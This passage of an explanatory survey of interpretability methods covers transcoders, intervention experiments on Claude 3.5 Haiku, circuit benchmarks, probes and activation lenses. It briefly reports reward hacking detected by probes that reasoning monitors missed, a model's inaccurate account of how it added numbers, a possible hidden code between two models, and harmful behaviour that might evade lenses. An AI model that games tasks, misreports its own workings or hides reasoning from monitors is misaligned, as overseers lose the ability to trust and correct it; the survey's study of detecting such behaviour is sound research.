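where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons, which check for the four ways in which a pair can differ:

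$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. The second layer has one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ. The network therefore needs two steps to compute the answer, and it can't give the answer without the second-layer neuron.

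The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table, including one for each of the four inputs with the answer "true", and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer did learn the second step, which combines the two comparisons. Someone who searched the CLT for that step would not find it, and the reconstruction error would be zero despite the omission.

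The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, whereas the lengths for two separate features would add up to 2. The penalty therefore increases less when an early feature writes to another layer than when a later feature becomes active.

A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but could be impossible for most of what a language model does. Still, the researchers saw signs of the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

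They also traced how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, which contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to the features in the CLT's graph, which suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows how Gemma actually recites the licence, so the CLT might be right. But the effects of suppressing the verb features suggest that they are real, and a search of the CLT graph alone would have missed them.

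### A transcoder that memorises

Per-layer transcoders can also get the right outputs in the wrong way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this point and produced the whole output for it. The three ordinary features for those positions shifted to be inactive on it. Using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

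With made-up weights, the extra feature might write $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three positions. This correctly gives (1, 1, 1) at the repeated point. If the third input drops to 0.5, the correct answer is (1, 1, 0.5), but this feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The original layer processes each position separately and doesn't treat the repeated point specially. Anyone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorized that point and would miss the operation it performs.

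Olah proposes comparing Jacobians as well as outputs, by penalising any difference in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in a real model, where superposition would blur the layer's own Jacobian. Comparing Jacobians may still be a useful check, since a transcoder that matches a layer's outputs but not its responses to small changes is probably using a different method.

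### Connections that do nothing useful

Researchers can find the right features and still misread how those features connect. To describe a model in general rather than on one prompt, they would read the virtual weights between features directly, but superposition forces these weights to overlap too. This overlap produces interference weights, which connect interpretable parts but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), an earlier note from Anthropic, suggests that analysing a whole model this way may depend on whether researchers can ignore these weights.

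In August 2026 Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study of these weights in a trained model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model is small enough that the researchers could check a connection against the entire training text, which they used as ground truth.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct connection from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other connections usually outweigh it, so its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from the same token.

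Turner and colleagues scored each connection on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness, which is how much the prediction loss rises when they remove it. A connection's size was a poor predictor of either score. For a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive connections came from positions in the text. These connections were nearly irrelevant, because position also affected the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled. The most important connections were negative ones that kept the feature off on other kinds of blank space. Someone who looked only at the largest positive connections would have wrongly concluded that position drives the feature, and would have missed these negative connections.

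Sorting by effectiveness works much better. The most effective connections in every sampled group were helpful, while the less effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

This still leaves far too much to read. The model has about 331 million weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, over a hundred times its original number of parameters. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and counting only the statistically clear cases would still leave tens of millions. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look simpler with a better set of features, but nobody has found one yet.

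## Testing a proposed mechanism by changing activations

Turner and colleagues could check a connection in their tiny model against its entire training text. Nobody can do that for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers test its attribution graphs by experiment. They change the activations of some of a graph's features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

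### How to change a feature

Suppose a feature has activation $a$ and writes along the decoder vector $W^\ell$ at layer $\ell$. To multiply its activation by $M$, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP's output $y^\ell$ with

$$y^\ell + (M-1)\,a\,W^\ell$$

Setting $M$ to 0, called ablation, removes the feature's contribution. Setting it to 2 doubles the contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses the contribution's sign. If a feature adds 2 to the score for "Austin" and everything else adds 3, these settings give totals of 3, 7 and 1. To swap one concept for another, researchers suppress the features for the first concept and activate those for the second at a strength they choose.

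A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and part of what it writes to layer 3 may be a response to what it wrote to layer 2. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers while the model runs could therefore count the same effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them fixed, so only the layers after the range can react. In their experiments they also keep the attention patterns from the unaltered run.

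Part of the test is too easy when attention is frozen. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. The effect of A on B follows almost automatically from the fixed weights between them, so a better test is whether C and the output also change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the output as their most important evidence. They also label and group the features before measuring any effects, so they can't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

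The test is fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, check only whether the activations of other features go up or down, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt has two branches. One goes from Dallas to Texas, and the other goes from the word "capital" to features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both lead to "Austin". If the branches are separate, suppressing one should leave the other mostly unchanged.

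When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed. This fits the model's outputs, which were still capitals, but of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas ones.

The swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" is a stricter test because the graph predicts one particular wrong answer. Most of the kinds of damage that could stop a model from saying "Austin" would not make it say "Sacramento". Swaps also worked for places that are not US states, although some needed stronger activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

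The replication on Gemma 2 2B makes it less likely that the Texas step is specific to one model. Arora and colleagues found neurons for the same step in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct itself, so reconstruction error in a dictionary can't have produced that result.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

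If the model had already planned the rhyme at the line break, changing the "rabbit" and "habit" features there should change the end of the next line, and changing them elsewhere should not. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word's probability changed only when they did this at the line break.

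The graph also predicted that the plan would affect the words before the planned one. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making a comparison. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording at that point to suit "habit" instead. This is harder to explain by improvisation, because an improvising model wouldn't adjust its wording to suit a word it hadn't chosen yet.

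The researchers then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The ending of one poem about a gentle light changed from "peaceful night" to "verdant green". One listed success ends in "timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

The 70% result shows that activating such a feature can usually control the line, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans on its own.

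### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph again has two main branches. One computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table. The other estimates the sum at around 92. Together they give 95. Suppressing the last-digit branch should therefore make the last digit wrong but leave the answer close to 95.

| Features suppressed | Model's answer |
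|---|---|
| none | 95 |
| first number ends in 6 | 98 |
| second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| 6 + 9 table entry | spread over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | spread over a wider range |

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the last digits, the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for rough size instead, the last-digit branch stayed intact. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to. Adding the remaining last digit to itself doesn't explain both of the model's answers. It would give 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would give 92 when the 9 is missing, and the model answered 91.

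Lindsey and colleagues also tested a more precise prediction in a setting where the addition is less obvious. The same 6 + 9 feature is active in some academic citations, because a journal's volume number and founding date determine the year. Claude 3.5 Haiku dated volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with a 9 + 9 feature, which should make the year end in 8, the model answered 1998.

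When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph shows no such procedure. Failing to find a carrying step is more informative than most searches that find nothing, because the interventions support a different method. The model could still also use carrying in a part of the computation that the graph leaves out.

### How well graphs predict effects in general

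Researchers choose case studies partly because they work, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, measured the effect on later features, and compared these effects with the graph's influence scores for the same pairs. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72.

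Few pairs of features had a high influence score but no measured effect, or a low score but a large effect. A feature's influence score also predicted how much ablating it would change the output, and did so better than its activation or its direct edge to the output. But the 0.72 probably overstates the graphs' accuracy, since it includes some direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. It is also calculated from absolute values, so it doesn't measure whether a graph correctly shows which features excite others and which suppress them.

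Another check compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and recorded how each model's activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the largest dictionary in the 18-layer model, the similarity was 0.6–0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, close to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, the smallest error possible at a similarity of 0.8 even with the best scaling.

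The errors compounded over later layers, and errors in the size of the shifts grew much faster than errors in their direction. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. A larger dictionary can therefore reproduce a model's activations better on ordinary text but predict the effects of changing them less accurately. A graph is also more reliable for a single step than for a long chain. If a researcher suppresses an early feature and the predicted effect does not appear ten layers later, the graph may be wrong about the chain of effects even though the feature matters in some other way.

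### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each case study uses its own prompts and measures, which makes the methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) gives everyone the same tasks and the same four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Teams submit a circuit, a small part of the network that they think is responsible for a behaviour. MIB's circuits consist mainly of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, rather than dictionary features.

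One task asks a model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct answer is "Mary". To test a circuit, the benchmark keeps it running on the original sentence and replaces everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual sentence, which has a different answer. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

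$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing kept and 3 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark calculates this for circuits of different sizes and combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with faithfulness. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction, so 0 is best.

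*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public competition. The table compares two entries with a standard gradient-based method and random circuits.

| Method | Names, GPT-2: CMD | Names, GPT-2: CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5: CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.75 | – | 0.73 | – |
| standard gradient method | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
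| average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| removing unstable connections | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

All three methods are far better than chance, but none is best on every measure. Removing connections whose effect changed sign between samples worked well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B it gave a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the standard method.

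A CPR above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. Such a circuit does the task well but misdescribes the model, and someone looking for unwanted behaviour might care most about the components it omits.

The newest comparison has the same problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components, and compares it with another recent method, Matryoshka Attribution. On the benchmark's public test questions, JuntaLearner did better on CMD and Matryoshka Attribution did better on CPR, but most of its CPR lead came from overshooting the full model. Arora and colleagues found that their own method, RelP, did best on the benchmark among methods that score components by their estimated contribution.

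MIB has a separate track for finding a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Each method identifies a candidate location for the variable in the model. The benchmark then copies the value there from one prompt into another and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Averaged over layers, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than the model's ordinary coordinates in all 12 comparisons where both had a score. On the country task in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, swaps succeeded 50% of the time with SAE features and 53% with ordinary coordinates. Both methods used examples to learn which units to swap.

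The track also includes carrying the 1 in addition. The strongest baseline for Llama, a trained method called distributed alignment search, succeeded 54% of the time on average for carrying and 65% at the best layer. It averaged 94% for finding the answer to a multiple-choice question. The low score for carrying is consistent with the model adding in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, but the method may have missed the variable.

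Two newer methods that allow nonlinear transformations reached 70% on the country task, compared with 58% for distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that methods this flexible might appear to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. A successful swap would then reflect what the method learned in training rather than what the model computes.

### Why harmful intent makes a model answer wrongly

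Interventions can also help rule out explanations. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

A model that consistently avoided the right answer would score near zero, and one that answered at random would score about 50%. The result therefore looks more like interference than a reliable strategy of giving wrong answers. Goel and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, tested three explanations.

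The harmful context might have made the model treat the wrong option as true. One test of this explanation used the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues had found on multiple-choice questions. These features were weaker than before but still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. This counts against the explanation if the features are a good measure of what the model treats as true.

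The attention heads that copy the chosen letter often attended to the wrong option, so something must have interfered before the final layers. If the model had selected the correct option and reversed its choice only at the end, those heads should still have attended more to the correct option.

The remaining explanation was that features related to refusal disrupted these heads. Goel and colleagues found one such feature, which is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering negatively with this feature raised accuracy to 93%. Restricting the steering to the queries of a subset of middle-layer heads had the same result, so the improvement is less likely to come from a general effect on the model.

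The researchers first suspected that this feature worked directly against the "correct answer" features, but they found almost no interaction between them. Instead, it interacted with features for harmful phrases. In a typical head that selects answers, this combination lowered attention by 3.4 standard deviations compared with 1,000 random pairs of features. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% on the questions with harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared only after that training.

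### When an intervention changes nothing

All of these cases depend on an intervention having an effect. If someone ablates a feature and the output stays the same, the feature may play no role on that prompt. But the model might produce the same answer another way, or the ablation might have removed only part of the concept's representation.

Suppose two components, A and B, can each contribute to an answer. The table gives the model's preference for that answer in two made-up networks.

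| Components running | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A tests whether it is necessary. In the first network, this changes nothing because either A or B can produce the answer alone. Switching A on while B is off tests whether A is sufficient. This produces the answer in the first network but not in the second, where A does nothing without B. Either test can therefore give a null result even when A plays an important part.

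Arora and colleagues measure both properties for a whole circuit. They use faithfulness for sufficiency, with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. For necessity, they ablate the circuit and calculate the same ratio for what is left. They call this completeness, and confusingly, a perfect score is 0, which means that nothing of the behaviour remains. (It is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

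In the first network, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but the worst possible completeness, also 1, because it leaves out B. MIB's circuit track measures only faithfulness, so this circuit would get a perfect score. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons that were nearly perfect on both measures. Keeping these neurons preserved the behaviour, and removing them nearly eliminated it.

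Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, analyse why testing connections one at a time can fail. If two connections make small changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to the input of the same component, the effect of making both changes differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta_2$$

where $Q$ is a table of second derivatives describing how the model's score curves as that input changes. When this is not zero, no separate score for each connection can fully describe what they do together. In the first made-up network, ablating A and B separately has no effect, and ablating both lowers the preference by 4. (The formula is only for small changes, so it wouldn't give this number exactly.)

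Testing every pair is feasible for a small graph, such as the pruned 55-node graph for "The International Advanced Security Group", which has 1,485 pairs. But a backup that becomes active only after the main component fails won't be in the graph, because graphs contain only active features. Ameisen and colleagues note that inactive components could correct for an ablation. Their standard intervention could also hide some of this compensation, because it prevents MLPs within the chosen layers from reacting and attention from shifting.

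Ablating a feature can also remove only part of a concept's effect. Suppose five features for one concept each add 0.6 to the input of a later feature with a threshold of 1. Ablating one reduces the total from 3 to 2.4, so the later feature stays active. A researcher would have to ablate four to switch it off. Reversing the sign of two has the same effect as ablating four, because each reversal subtracts 1.2.

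This may be why researchers so often need strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" on a prompt about the word "small". They used six times the normal activation, though about four times was enough to change the answer in English, French and Chinese. A single test at normal strength would have shown no effect. But very strong interventions can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text and produce effects that have little to do with the feature's usual role.

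Goel and colleagues got a null result of this kind. If features for harmful phrases reduce attention to the correct answer, suppressing their main "harm detection" feature on that answer should restore accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. When they boosted the same feature on the wrong answer, accuracy rose to 81%, so the feature can affect which option the model chooses. They suggest that the model may detect harm through several features across many layers, so that suppressing one leaves enough of the signal intact. Part of the signal may also be in the reconstruction error, which changing features would not remove.

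The result also depends on what a researcher substitutes for the original activation. The features for "capital" should be about equally active on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". A researcher who copied the features' values from the Oakland prompt would therefore change almost nothing and might conclude that the features were irrelevant, even though suppressing them directly shows that they matter.

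To tell these cases apart, a researcher can look at the features between the ablated one and the output. If the next features weaken but the output doesn't change, a later part of the model is probably compensating. If they don't weaken, the model may not be using the ablated feature, or related features may be supplying the same information, which she can test by ablating them all together. She should also measure the answer's probability, because it could fall from 99% to 80% without changing the model's top choice. The same checks apply when researchers suppress a model's signs of recognising a test and its behaviour doesn't change.

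## Comparing dictionaries with probes, lenses and written explanations

Researchers can suppress or boost a feature only after they have found it. When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, they can search the same activations with another tool. A probe looks for a concept chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a short text. All three find some things that dictionaries miss, but they also miss others.

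### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, and records the model's activation $h$ for each text at a chosen layer and token. The probe consists of a vector $w$ and a number $b$, which turn an activation into a probability:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method takes the difference between average activations, as with the refusal direction. Either way, running the probe takes little more than one dot product. Getting the labels is harder, because the researcher has to know what to look for and have examples of it.

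### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could compete with probes at detecting prompts from users who want help doing harm. They trained the detectors on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. These included harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

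Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features learned the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but clearly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than a probe that could use every accidental pattern in the activations.

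Part of the gap came from the text used to train the dictionary, and further training on chat data closed about half of the gap. The dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also lost some of the information. A linear probe trained on the original dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones, so testing on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of this loss.

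A researcher with only this dictionary might have reported that the model had no feature for harmful intent, although a probe could detect it almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the probe may combine many simpler ones, such as danger and violence. In the second case, the dictionary could correctly list the model's concepts and still not help someone find out whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

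Other tests gave similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, mainly when many of the labels were wrong, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is for such tasks. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues for detecting concepts and steering models.

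### Finding what nobody asked for

Defenders of dictionaries reply that dictionaries are mainly useful for revealing unexpected concepts, whereas these comparisons all tested concepts that someone had already chosen and labelled. For example, in an early version of the DeepMind study's data, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could succeed by using the punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before they ran the comparison. The linear probe would probably have learned the same false cues, so its near-perfect score was partly due to the dictionary having revealed the problem.

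Kantamneni and colleagues found such problems without a dictionary, by looking at which ordinary texts scored highest on a linear probe. If the top texts for a "harmful intent" probe are all questions, the probe has learned the wrong thing. This is a good way to check an existing probe, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought to build a probe for. Smith and colleagues reduced their work on SAEs after these results but still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

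Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses the same check. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial examples of code, then looked for the internet texts that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in a faint signal. Neither text resembles the training examples much, so the direction probably represents something broader than a quirk of the code. Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases missed by language models monitoring the written reasoning.

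### What a probe's failure or success shows

A linear probe can fail because the model represents the concept in a form that one direction can't capture. For example, linear probes for black and white pieces did badly on the Othello model. This could happen if the model stores whether a piece belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black as separate coordinates, since the piece's color depends on the combination of the two.

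| Piece belongs to | Player to move | Activation | Colour of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | Black | (1, 1) | black |
| player to move | White | (1, −1) | white |
| opponent | Black | (−1, 1) | white |
| opponent | White | (−1, −1) | black |

The two black cases are at opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates them from the white ones, so a linear probe for colour can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, even though the product of the two coordinates determines the colour exactly.

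A nonlinear probe could learn to multiply the coordinates and would succeed every time. But like the flexible swapping methods that Arad and colleagues warn about, it might be doing a calculation that the model never does. Any probe can also fail because the researcher has too few examples or looks at the wrong layer or token. Smith and colleagues got their best results from one particular layer, either by taking the highest value over the whole prompt or by reading the token that ends the user's turn.

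A probe's success, as in the Texas example, shows only that the information is present. Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful even when a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing it. A probe that classifies such prompts correctly detects information that did not lead the model to refuse. Likewise, without an intervention, we can't tell whether a signal that accompanies reward hacking causes the cheating or only records it.

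### Reading an activation as a list of words

The Jacobian lens is the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs into words. It needs neither labels nor a dictionary. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, researchers calculate one matrix:

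$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t'\ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would alter the final layer's stream at the same or a later token $t'$. The $\mathbb{E}$ means that they average this over positions in a thousand texts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

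$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's final matrix, and softmax turns its scores for the tokens into probabilities.

Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a concept from how the model uses it on one prompt. In a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the "spider" concept makes "eight" more likely. In most other texts, it makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, but not "eight". The average therefore keeps the link to "spider" and weakens the link to "eight".

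*J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22–24, then body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The logit lens, an older method that uses the final matrix without the Jacobian, shows "spider" only after layer 26. To test whether the concept affected the answer, the researchers at Anthropic also swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar prompt, and its answer changed from 8 to 6.

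### Concepts that the lens misses

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it shows "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A concept with no short name may not appear in a recognisable form.

The lens is also limited to what the model is disposed to say, so it can miss information the model is using. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a passage that breaks off where the next word should be an adjective. When asked to predict the next word, Sonnet 4.5 answered "unacceptable", so it had followed the grammar, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers instead asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The lens therefore passed this positive control only when the question was about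 the part of speech.

Changing what the lens reads can leave part of a behaviour intact. *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude as it read a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. *Verbalizable Representations* therefore warns that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the representations that the lens reads.

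These representations make up a small part of the activations. In the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are typically active at once, and together explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. But variance doesn't measure importance. When the researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest, the readable part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. This is good evidence that the lens covers much of what the model can report, but no evidence about how much it covers of what the model does without reporting.

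Lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The original researchers could not tell whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. *R-lens* shows that the lens was at least part of the problem. The R-lens changes how the derivatives are calculated, for example by treating the normalisation denominators as constants, so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the final layer. On the word "Verona", it ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. The change made no difference in the smallest models tested, and its advantage grew with model size.

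Small models may be a problem for the original lens too. *J-Lens*, an attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, found that the logit lens did better, even on a task where the theory behind the J-lens predicted the opposite. The replication first used 30 texts instead of about a thousand, but increasing this to 150 hardly changed the result. Nobody knows how large a model has to be for the J-lens to work well, so an empty reading from a small model is especially hard to interpret.

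The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache reviewed the work more favourably. According to *J-Space*, they see strong evidence that the model makes some information available for many purposes at once, as their theory of conscious access requires. Their conclusion is about how the model organises information, not how often the lens fails to detect a concept.

In October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey published a revision called the J++ lens. Some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also adopts the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious words. In their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. A search that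 found nothing with the July version is therefore worth repeating with the J++ lens, although the new lens still assigns one direction to each token and detects only what the model might say.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can express what a list of single words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

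$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

Without training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of texts, after which they explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor reproduce the activations, which raises this to 60–80%.

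The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions carry real information by using five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Results improved with training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they measure progress during training rather than any advantage over simpler methods.

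The pair could also have developed a private code, in which phrases stand for something other than what they say. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the usable information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

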